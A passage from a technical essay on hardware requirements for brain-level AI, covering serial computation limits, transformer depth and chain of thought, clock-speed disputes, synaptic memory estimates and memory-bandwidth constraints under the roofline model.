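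Whether Gustafson's formula or Amdahl's applies to thinking depends on what the extra cores are for. A company that uses them to answer more people's questions, or to run a network with more units in each layer, has enlarged the problem, so Gustafson's formula applies. Amdahl's applies when someone wants the answer to a single question sooner. It also applies when a forecaster asks whether a machine can match a brain in real time, because the brain fixes both the amount of work and the deadline. Gustafson's reply therefore supports claims about how many human-level systems a cluster could run, but gives little support to claims about how quickly any one of them would finish a proof.

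### Problems that stay serial

The serial share is an input to both formulas, but a better method, such as adding numbers in pairs, can reduce it. For some problems, there may be no such method. Complexity theorists study this by looking at how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, n.

A problem belongs to the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It also belongs to NC, a class within P, if a parallel machine can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, using a number of cores that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, log n (to base two) is about 20, so a method that takes (log n)² steps needs about 400. Matrix multiplication and matrix inversion are both in NC, but mathematicians had to invent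 a new method to show this for inversion, because the textbook method, Gaussian elimination, works through the rows in order.

The problems least likely to be in NC are the *P-complete* ones. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. Each gate depends on the gates that feed it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through them in order. Another example is predicting whether a given cell in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to their neighbours, will be alive after T steps. A fast parallel method for any one P-complete problem would yield fast parallel methods for everything in P. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, write that these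 problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions".

The claim that P-complete problems are inherently serial depends on the unproven assumption that NC and P are different. Most researchers believe they are, mainly because decades of searching have produced no fast parallel method for any P-complete problem.

A P-complete problem can still run much faster on more cores. On a Game of Life grid with a million cells, a million cores can run the game nearly a million times faster than one core by updating every cell at once. But they presumably can't reach step 1,000 without computing the 999 steps before it. A brain simulation is similar, because it has 10^14 synapses to process at each moment and each moment depends on the last. For forecasting, whether a task is in NC therefore matters less than whether the machine can finish the task's dependent steps before the deadline.

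### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They criticize researchers for reporting a model's computation as a single FLOP count, as if width (operations done side by side) and depth (operations done in sequence) were interchangeable. Their hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how a system changes over time, progress requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, many easy puzzles together may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many squares independently.

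Their definition comes from complexity theory. A problem is *parallel* if a network can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a power of n and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log n. Every other problem is *inherently serial*. They call the parallel class TC, which is the same as NC. The restriction on width is essential because, although widening a network often allows it to be shallower, the width may have to grow exponentially, which soon makes the network impossible to build or train.

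Researchers have proposed four kinds of problem as inherently serial. One is predicting cellular automata such as Rule 110, a row of cells that can carry out any computation even though only eight rules update it. Another is predicting the motion of many bodies. Physicists have shown that colliding billiard balls can be arranged to act as a computer, so an exact method for predicting the motion of any set of balls would also have to predict the result of any computation.

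Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about sequential decisions in an environment they constructed. An agent chooses between two logic circuits and earns more for picking the one where a "true" signal travels through more gates. If NC and P differ, any decision rule that is parallel in their sense will earn an arbitrarily small share of the best possible reward on some circuits. The environment is artificial, and they say that parallel rules may still do well in applications that can tolerate rare disasters.

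The last kind of work is answering mathematical questions. A school word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity follows from earlier ones, which resembles the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic gates. But if the solution uses each intermediate result only once, the graph is an ordinary arithmetic expression, and Brent showed in 1974 how to evaluate those in a number of parallel rounds that grows only with the logarithm of their length. That speedup may not be available when a solution reuses its results many times, but school problems have few steps anyway. The argument that extra cores don't help may be stronger for research mathematics, but there it rests on analogy.

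In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. The number of connections between two layers grows with the square of their width, so the wider network had over 100 times as many connections and did over 100 times as much arithmetic for each decision. Ranking the two networks by FLOP count would therefore have put the worse one first.

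Other researchers tested a language model on mathematics problems, comparing one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total computation. The long chains did consistently better. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, voting levelled off while longer reasoning kept helping, up to the limit of how much text the model could handle. This is decent evidence that parallel attempts don't fully replace sequential ones, but voting is a poor way to use parallel computation because no attempt can use results from the others. A system that passed useful partial results between attempts might narrow the gap.

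Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers the hardest instances of a problem, and that most instances that come up in practice may have shortcuts. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. A weather forecaster, for example, can predict rain without knowing the position of every molecule. And for problems harder than those in P, the total work will probably become too large to do before its order matters. The researchers call for experiments that measure how serial real tasks are.

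### How writing adds depth

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once. A single pass through a 96-layer model uses 96 layers, whether the input is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a circuit of constant depth can simulate a transformer's single pass, provided the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The circuit is made of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Such circuits can solve only the problems in a class called TC⁰, which is probably a small part of NC. If some problems in P need more than a logarithmic amount of memory, as is widely believed but unproven, then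 no such transformer can accurately solve certain systems of linear equations in one pass. Developers can train transformers on thousands of chips because the design is easy to parallelise, and Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to parallelise will have similar limits.

Even a simple shuffling game can reach this limit. Somebody reorders five cups many times, and the player has to say where each cup ends up. The shuffles can be combined in pairs, like the numbers in a sum, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. Complexity theorists doubt that any constant depth is enough without exponential width. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that had to answer immediately would fail on long enough games.

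But a transformer can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle. To generate text, the model makes a full pass through its layers to choose one token, adds the token to its input and makes another pass. The result from the last layer on one pass is available to the first layer on the next, so each new token can add as many sequential steps as the model has layers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model that generates 32,768 tokens. It goes through 96 × 32,768 layers, or about 3.1 million, one after another. When developers train the model on a text of the same length, the text already exists, so the model can process every position at once and goes through only 96 layers in sequence.

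Intermediate text of this kind is called *chain of thought*. In theory it removes the depth limit, because a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can generate a number of tokens polynomial in the input's length. This result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. It also assumes that the model uses the extra text for steps that depend on each other, whereas real chains of thought contain much repetition.

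Repeated passes don't always add depth, however. *Diffusion models*, which companies use mostly to generate images and video, start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Each step works on the output of the last, as in chain of thought. But Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the network that removes the noise has constant depth, the model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, even with infinitely many steps.

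The proof relies on how fast the process converges. The error from taking only T steps is roughly proportional to d/T, where d is the number of independent directions in which correct outputs can vary. When d stays fixed, some fixed number of steps makes the model right more than half the time, however large the problem. Because each step has constant depth, a fixed number of them does too. A majority vote over many runs then makes the answer reliable, and it also has constant depth. Later steps only refine an answer that is already settled. This fits experiments in which image quality stopped improving after about 300 steps, and in which a language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

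The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem, as a long written solution's might. It also doesn't apply to networks trained badly or for some purpose other than removing noise, which could in principle use the steps for arbitrary computation. When it does apply, it is a good reason to be careful with FLOP counts, because running a diffusion model for 1,000 steps instead of ten takes 100 times as many operations but may not let it solve any more problems.

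### The dispute over clock speed

The time a chain takes depends on both the number of steps and the speed of each step. Neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, and a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second. People have concluded from this that AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than humans.

Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calls this a sloppy argument, because no useful computation finishes in one tick. His figures are for the A100, the NVIDIA GPU that preceded the H100. Reading from the A100's nearest cache, a small fast memory next to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With other delays added, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to complete any matrix multiplication, the operation that computes the weighted sums for a layer of a neural network. It needs about 100 microseconds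 for one large enough to use most of its arithmetic units. A large language model of the time had about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications in sequence in each:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

Erdil observes that this is close to human reading speed. He recommends comparing throughput instead, for example the total FLOP/s of all the world's AI systems against the 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s of eight billion people at 10^15 each.

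The calculation describes older hardware, and chips with large on-chip memories now generate tokens far faster. Even the A100 could do each multiplication in less than 100 microseconds if it were used less efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. To get multiplications that small, an operator would have to divide the model among many chips and leave most of their arithmetic units idle, which few customers would have paid for.

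Erdil estimates that one pass through a leading model takes 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP, so a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s has enough processing power for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. It can reach those rates by serving many requests at once, but by his estimate a single line of thought gets only 50 tokens a second. Throughput is therefore the right measure of how much thinking a machine does in a day, but it overstates how fast the machine finishes one piece of thinking by a factor of 20 to 200.

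In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI hardware proposed building a separate multiplier for every weight in the network. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Another commenter replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300 kilohertz if a signal had to cross the chip on every tick. The engineer answered that nobody would use one giant chip with one clock, and that many smaller chips could each compute part of a layer and pass the results on through optical links. The engineer also conceded that such a machine would make little commercial sense, because slower, shared hardware earns more for the same silicon.

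Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the argument in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of AI. They wrote that even if the work of one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations, a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human. Critics objected that a spike involves far more computation than that. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the objection confuses the total number of operations with the number that have to happen in sequence. A more detailed model of the neuron needs more hardware, but it doesn't slow the machine down unless the extra operations depend on one another. Harms saw no reason to think that capturing a spike takes more than 1,000 operations in sequence.

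Harms is probably right about the arithmetic. The earlier estimate of twenty dependent FLOP per neural step, at about eight ticks each, comes to 160 ticks, well within the allowance of 1,000. But the delays Erdil describes come mainly from fetching data and starting each operation, which a count of arithmetic steps omits. Harms himself thinks moving information may be the greater bottleneck. He adds that wires are still much better at it than nerves, which carry signals at about 100 metres per second at best, while signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light.

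The two positions are closer than they look, since Erdil describes the machines that companies were running and Harms describes what machines could do. In one step, a neuron weights its inputs and adds them up, and a matrix multiplication does roughly the same for a whole layer. At Erdil's 100 microseconds per multiplication, the A100 takes 10,000 such steps a second, compared with about 100 for the brain. So even the sceptic's figures give the machine a hundredfold advantage in serial speed. Whether it thinks a hundred times faster depends on how many steps it needs for each thought, and there is little evidence about that. In 1997, good chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only when they had far more time, because they worked by examining enormous numbers of positions.

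### Which human tasks are deep?

The one-second tasks behind the hundred-step observation, such as recalling a fact, seem to be shallow. Engineers have already built shallow methods for some of them, which is independent evidence for this. ResNet-152 labels a photograph in a single pass through 152 layers, and language models answer many factual questions without writing anything down first.

Long calculations, proofs, planning and keeping track of a changing situation seem to need more sequential steps. People take longer over them and write down intermediate results, and language models do better on them when they write longer chains of reasoning. But people may take a long time for other reasons. Someone looking for a proof may try twenty ideas in turn because she can attend to only one at a time, while a machine could try all twenty at once. We can't tell from the theorems which of these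 tasks need many sequential steps, since the theorems concern worst cases and depend on NC and P being different. The evidence that any particular human task *must* take many sequential steps is weak.

The evidence for a ceiling is much better, because slow neurons limit how many sequential steps human thought can take, as in the earlier example of the week-long paper review. Even at the rate Erdil calculated for the A100, a machine could take an hour's worth of those steps in 36 seconds, or in six minutes if neurons took a step every millisecond, about as fast as they can fire. Inherently serial work is therefore unlikely to stop a machine with the reference brain's throughput from keeping up with a person, provided its program needs no more than about a hundred times as many sequential steps as the brain does.

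## How much memory would be needed, and can computation replace it?

A machine with enough processing speed also needs enough memory to store its program's knowledge. The early forecasters considered memory but left it out of their estimates, because they expected any computer that was fast enough to have enough memory too. That was a reasonable inference from the computers of the time, but it is wrong for the reference chip. How far the chip's memory falls short depends on how much of a brain it has to store.

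### One byte for every operation per second

Moravec noticed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each operation they could do per second, or one megabyte per MIPS. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, and a supercomputer of 1990 had a billion. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a machine takes to run through its memory once, which is one second at this ratio.

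He attributed the steady ratio to what customers wanted. The first Apple Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte. People thought it very fast, but it could run only small programs. Apple added memory in later models without raising the speed, and the last of these, with four megabytes, ran large programs intolerably slowly. Customers deciding whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory end up with about as much memory as the processor can go through in one second, since people don't like to wait much longer than that.

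The brain also seemed to fit the pattern of one megabyte per MIPS. Moravec had already estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, and 100 trillion synapses at one byte each hold 100 million megabytes. The match is weaker than it looks because the byte per synapse was a guess and the speed estimate depended on his choice to scale up from the retina by volume.

Bostrom used the ratio of memory to speed to argue that speed was the critical parameter. He estimated that each synapse carries 100 signals per second but probably stores only about a byte, so the brain needs 10^17 operations per second and 5 × 10^14 bytes. A computer with one byte for each operation per second would therefore have 200 times the memory it needed by the time it was fast enough. He acknowledged that this argument might fail if efficient programs could cut the number of operations a thousandfold, as Moravec's estimate implied,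 because memory would then be the larger requirement. But he thought a program that could imitate a thousand neurons at a time would probably also need at most a tenth of the memory.

Lower firing rates remove most, but not all, of Bostrom's margin. The reference brain needs 10^14 bytes and 10^15 FLOP/s, so a machine with the old ratio of memory to processing speed would still have ten times the memory it needed. His conclusion would have held even with the corrected neuroscience if computers had kept that ratio.

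### How the ratio broke down

The reference chip has 80 GB of memory and performs 10^15 operations per second, which gives 8 × 10^-5 bytes per operation per second, about 1/12,500 of the old ratio. The comparison is loose because Moravec counted instructions instead of FLOP. But forecasters now state the brain's requirement in FLOP/s, so the relevant ratio for them is bytes per FLOP/s.

Consumer chips show the same imbalance. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of the NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It has 24 GB of memory, about 3,500 times less than it would have at one byte per FLOP/s.

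Storing the reference brain's 10^14 bytes takes 1,250 H100s, although one could do the arithmetic. A single brain would therefore use less than 0.1% of their combined processing power. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would expect the hardware ten to fifteen years too early, because that is how long a 1,250-fold improvement takes at the doubling times Bostrom used, 12 to 18 months.

Moravec allowed for exceptions to his ratio, such as audio and video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte. GPUs began as video processors, and they turned out to suit neural networks because a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to many inputs. Byrnes also quotes an economic reason from Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware. Memory is much cheaper when manufacturers put it on separate, specialised chips, and GPU designers have spent nearly all their extra transistors on doing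 more arithmetic in parallel.

The owner could use the spare processing power to run many copies of the brain, which could share one stored set of synapses as long as they didn't each go on learning different things. Each copy would still need its own record of its neurons' activity. At four bytes for each of 10^11 neurons, that record takes 400 GB, so each copy would need at least five chips for memory but only one for arithmetic, however many copies the owner ran. Memory would still be in short supply, but much less so than for a single brain.

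### How many bytes is a synapse?

Moravec's estimate of one byte per synapse has held up fairly well. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. The block was about six micrometres on a side and contained 449 synapses. Most were on spines, small knobs that stick out from a dendrite. Spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses.

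Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and belong to the same cell, so experience should have given them the same strength. Any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the two spine heads were nearly identical in size, with a median coefficient of variation (a pair's standard deviation divided by its mean) of 0.083.

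Across all the spines, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of sizes that can be told apart in that range is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

The factor of 1.015 comes from requiring an ideal observer to distinguish neighbouring sizes 69% of the time. Twenty-six sizes correspond to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A stricter requirement of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold.

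The sample was small and came from one part of the hippocampus, CA1. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used a different counting method, found 24 sizes and put the capacity between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. Twenty-four equally common sizes would give the upper figure. But *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or two bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. If two neighbouring regions differ this much, applying either figure to the whole brain is risky. Still, the reference brain needs 59 TB at 4.7 bits per synapse and 25 TB at two bits, so even the lower measurement is only a factor of four below Moravec's guess.

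A brain can't use all of that precision at once. Synapses often fail to release their chemicals when a spike arrives, so a single spike reveals little about a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out this randomness would take between 145 and 1,306 spikes, depending on how often the synapse fails. At the reference brain's one spike per second, that would take 2.4 to 22 minutes. A machine might therefore manage with coarser weights for anything a person does in a second.

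The brain may also hold much less knowledge than its synapses could store. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model in which each synapse has only two strengths and memories fade over time. When there are many synapses, the information they store grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses store ten times as much. A program that stored only the knowledge might therefore need much less memory than one that copied every synapse.

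The total rises because the program must also store which neuron each synapse connects to, and the reference brain's one byte per synapse holds only the strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of target as a separate store of information, worth log₂ n bits if there are n possible targets. For 10^11 neurons this is about 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. Targets and strengths together would then take about 5.6 × 10^14 bytes, or 7,000 reference chips. Most connections are local, so a program could use shorter addresses. A table with an entry for every possible pair of neurons would need no addresses, but it would have 10^22 entries, almost all of them zero.

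Someone mapping the brain would want to store even more. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) estimates the storage for such a map, and its fullest model records the position and radius of both sides of every synapse. A machine that only had to think could presumably leave these details out.

### What a brain stores and what it knows

Byrnes thinks counting synapses is the wrong way to estimate memory. He gave a 75% chance that, about three years after people learn how to build a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run it at human speed. That would require everything the system knows to fit in a few gigabytes.

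His estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 GB at 32 bits each. He guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 GB, and that it would still contain 100 times as much information as any person has about subjects such as grammar, celebrities and insects. A person would then hold about 1 GB of this knowledge. He assigns that knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the whole cortex would store 10 GB. As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 GB, and he finds even that rate rather high.

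10 GB spread over 10^14 synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes gives two reasons why a brain might need so many synapses for so little information. First, the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which must separately learn to detect edges in its own part of the scene, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Second, synapses do calculations as well as store information. If a piece of knowledge is used in 1,000 calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it, while a chip can fetch the same stored copy 1,000 times.

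In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes reckons those books would take 3 GB or more as compressed text. A system that used the full 100 GB would not fit on an RTX 4090 and would slightly exceed the memory of an H100. Byrnes still kept his 75% figure, because 100 GB is an upper limit and he had already allowed for errors of this size.

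He also expects short-term information to take little memory, because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But storing one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, twice his original figure for everything the brain has learned. His estimate therefore requires a program that doesn't track individual neurons, which he thinks programmers will be able to write.

| What the machine stores | Memory | Reference chips needed to hold it |
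|---|---|---|
| Learned information, Byrnes's first limit | 10 GB | 1 |
| Learned information, his revised limit | 100 GB | 2 |
| Every synapse at 2 bits | 25 TB | 313 |
| Every synapse at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 735 |
| Every synapse at one byte | 100 TB | 1,250 |
| Every synapse at one byte, with its target | 560 TB | 7,000 |

Cannell accepts that the information in a brain probably comes to much less than 10^14 bytes, but he argues that this doesn't determine how much memory an efficient machine needs, because compact storage makes computation slower. In one of his examples, a neural network encodes a three-dimensional scene in little space, but a program has to use every parameter to work out how one point looks. A tree or a hash table, which stores each part of the scene at its own address, takes far more space but lets the program find any point in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain's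 language areas compute much the same thing as a language model, but in the larger form that needs less computation for each use.

If he is right, a machine that squeezed the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would need extra arithmetic. A machine that kept all 10^14 synapses would have to fetch them from memory. Cannell reckons this takes about one byte per FLOP, or 10^14 bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can fetch only 10^12. The model would therefore need 100 of these GPUs for bandwidth alone, even though one has roughly enough FLOP/s on paper. (Engineers calculate limits of this kind with the roofline model.) But 100 RTX 4090s have only 2.4 TB of memory in total, and storing the synapses at one byte each would take more than 4,000 GPUs. On Cannell's assumptions, then, capacity is a tighter limit than the bandwidth he emphasises.

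Byrnes replied that if the brain uses extra synapses to save computation, it should get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He assumes a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, the tenth of it that does what GPT-3 does would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure closer to 8 × 10^11 and the brain's anywhere from 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12, which makes them about equal. His figure for GPT-3 is probably better, since a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter and a backward pass about four, for a total near 10^12. But we can't conclude much from the comparison, because nobody knows how many passes through GPT-3 are equivalent to one human thought.

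Cannell also argued that the brain's extra synapses let it learn from less data. By his estimate, GPT-3 trained on nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person encounters. This explanation is more promising than the idea that the extra synapses save arithmetic, and Byrnes has since accepted part of it. He now suggests that most of the brain's capacity may hold a vast number of tentative hypotheses, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. Once a system has finished learning, its makers can discard the unneeded hypotheses and keep the small part that proved useful, as AI developers do when they train a large model and compress it.

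But Byrnes also thinks that a real human-level system would have to keep learning while it works. He answers that the tentative hypotheses would matter for less than 1% of the brain's signals, and that the rest could use a compact store of what the system currently believes. The machine would then read the hypotheses much less often, but it would still have to store them, perhaps on cheaper, slower memory. Byrnes points out that people often fail to remember something until a remark reminds them of it, which suggests that most of what a brain stores is dormant at any moment.

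Byrnes has the better argument for a system that has finished learning, although his 10 GB estimate depends on guesses about GPT-3. One commenter objected that the estimate assumes a language model already holds everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. There is little evidence that a few gigabytes would be enough for a system that learns from as little experience as a person does. Byrnes himself says that one of the likelier ways his conclusion could be badly wrong is that memory should be estimated by counting synapses, which would raise the requirement to 10 to 100 TB.

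### Recomputing connections instead of storing them

A program can also save memory by recomputing something whenever it needs it instead of storing it, as a pocket calculator does with square roots. This only helps if the machine has computation to spare. When Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, Byrnes answered that the chip can address only 16 MB of memory. He suspects that 16 MB can't hold enough knowledge and that the chip is too slow to make up for it by recomputing. A cluster of 1,250 H100s that is 99.9% idle has much more computation to spare for this.

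Brain modellers have used computation to reduce the memory needed for connections between neurons. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-equation model of a neuron, regenerated the connections of a simulated brain at every time step instead of storing them. In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny published a method that generates connections only as the simulation needs them.

Both methods work because such models usually draw their connections at random, following rules about which types of neuron connect and how often. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. If the program uses each neuron's number as its seed, it can generate that neuron's list of targets and connection strengths, deliver the spike, delete the list, and generate an identical one the next time the neuron fires.

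The amount of computation this takes depends on how often the program regenerates connections. Suppose that generating one connection takes 20 operations. The H100 has to use its ordinary arithmetic units for this, because it isn't matrix multiplication, and they do at most about 7 × 10^13 operations per second. Generating a connection for each of the 10^14 spikes that reach the reference brain's synapses every second takes 2 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 30 chips, compared with 7,000 to store all the strengths and targets. Regenerating all 10^14 connections every millisecond would take nearly 30,000 chips, far more than storing them. Regenerating them could still be the right choice for a researcher with a small computer, because a simulation can run much slower than real time, but it can't run at all if it doesn't fit in memory.

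Connections that have changed through learning are much harder to regenerate. A seed can reproduce a connection's strength only if the formula generated that strength. Once experience has altered it, the program has to store the new value or work it out again from the experience. For the reference brain at the age of 25, that would mean storing everything it had ever sensed and repeating about 8 × 10^23 operations, which would take a reference chip 25 years. Some of what people learn, such as the telephone numbers that Peek memorised, can't be calculated from any shorter description.

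Moravec points out that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify each connection among its hundred thousand or so neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, for 100 billion neurons, so it can't list the brain's connections. It must contain something more like a rule for growing regular structures, which learning then trims. A program could in principle use such a rule too, but biologists would first have to work out what it is.

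A program could also combine the two methods by generating the original connections and storing only those that learning has changed. If 1% of the reference brain's synapses had changed, and each change took one byte for the new strength and two for the synapse's place in the neuron's list, the changes would fill 3 TB, or 38 chips. If learning had changed more than a third of the synapses, storing the changes this way would take more memory than a plain table of all the strengths.

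## How does memory bandwidth limit the arithmetic a machine can use?

A machine with enough memory to hold the reference brain must still move the stored numbers to its arithmetic units. The reference chip can do about 10^15 operations per second but can fetch only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. A program must therefore do around 300 operations on each byte it fetches to use all of the chip's processing power.

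### The roofline model

Engineers estimate this loss with the *roofline model*, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed in 2008 for the multicore processors of the day:

attainable FLOP/s = min(P, B × I)

A program can run no faster than the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the chip's peak FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the program's *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it does per byte fetched from memory. If B × I is smaller than P, the program is *memory-bound*, and the chip's arithmetic units wait for data part of the time. Otherwise it is *compute-bound*. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the limit rises until intensity reaches P/B, the *ridge point*, and is flat after that. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) puts the H100's ridge point at about 295 operations per byte. Actual speed can be lower than this limit,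 which assumes that the chip fetches data and does arithmetic at the same time without either delaying the other.

Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors that fitted the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s, which raised the ridge point from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program that did one operation per byte gained nothing from the extra FLOP/s.

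Intensity varies widely between programs. Multiplying two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, two matrices in and one out, so the intensity can reach n/3 operations per byte. With 900 rows, that is high enough for the reference chip to use all its arithmetic capacity. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers takes only 2n² operations on about 2n² bytes, or one operation per byte, however large the matrix is. For sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, Williams and colleagues give 0.17 to 0.25 operations per byte at 64-bit precision. At 0.25, an H100 would reach at most 0.84 teraFLOP/s, just over 1% of its 64-bit peak.

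A programmer can often raise the intensity by keeping data in the chip's caches and finishing everything that needs it before fetching more. FlashAttention, a rewrite of one step in language models, runs 2.5 times as fast as the standard version on the same hardware, mostly because it accesses memory less often. But data that the caches can't hold still has to come from memory at least once each time the program needs it.

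### How far has bandwidth fallen behind?

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that, over two decades, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth (between chips) grew 1.4-fold. Over the 20 years, peak FLOP/s rose roughly 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. A program would have needed about 600 times the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) at the end of the period to use the same share of the peak.

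Part of the increase in FLOP/s probably came from doing arithmetic on shorter numbers, which are also quicker to fetch. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, avoid this problem by counting only 64-bit operations. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the rate of these operations rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold, or about 2.4-fold and 1.8-fold every two years. The gap grew more slowly than Gholami and his colleagues found, but it still widened nearly fivefold in a decade.

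*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) collects specifications for newer NVIDIA chips that complicate the trend. The ridge points here are each chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
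| H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

The imbalance between arithmetic and bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100 but has not grown since. NVIDIA gave the H200 the same arithmetic units as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth, an upgrade that would make no sense if only FLOP/s mattered. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research report, says the bandwidth shortage becomes more pronounced with each GPU generation, but the table's 16-bit figures support this only up to the H100.

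The B200 can also work on 4-bit numbers, at roughly 9 to 10 petaFLOP/s, which raises its ridge point above 1,100 operations per byte. But a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the B200 at 4 bits and the H100 at 16 bits both need about 600 operations per weight fetched to stay busy. The higher ridge point therefore doesn't mark a return to the old trend.

Ma and Patterson still expect the gap to widen. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory these chips use, became about 35% more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, while the price of bandwidth from ordinary memory chips fell by more than half. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, with eight stacks of the 2026 generation of HBM, could reach about 16 TB/s, twice the B200's bandwidth. Designers can still pay for more bandwidth, but a forecaster who extrapolates only the growth in FLOP/s assumes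 that they will keep buying enough.

### Supercomputers on two tests

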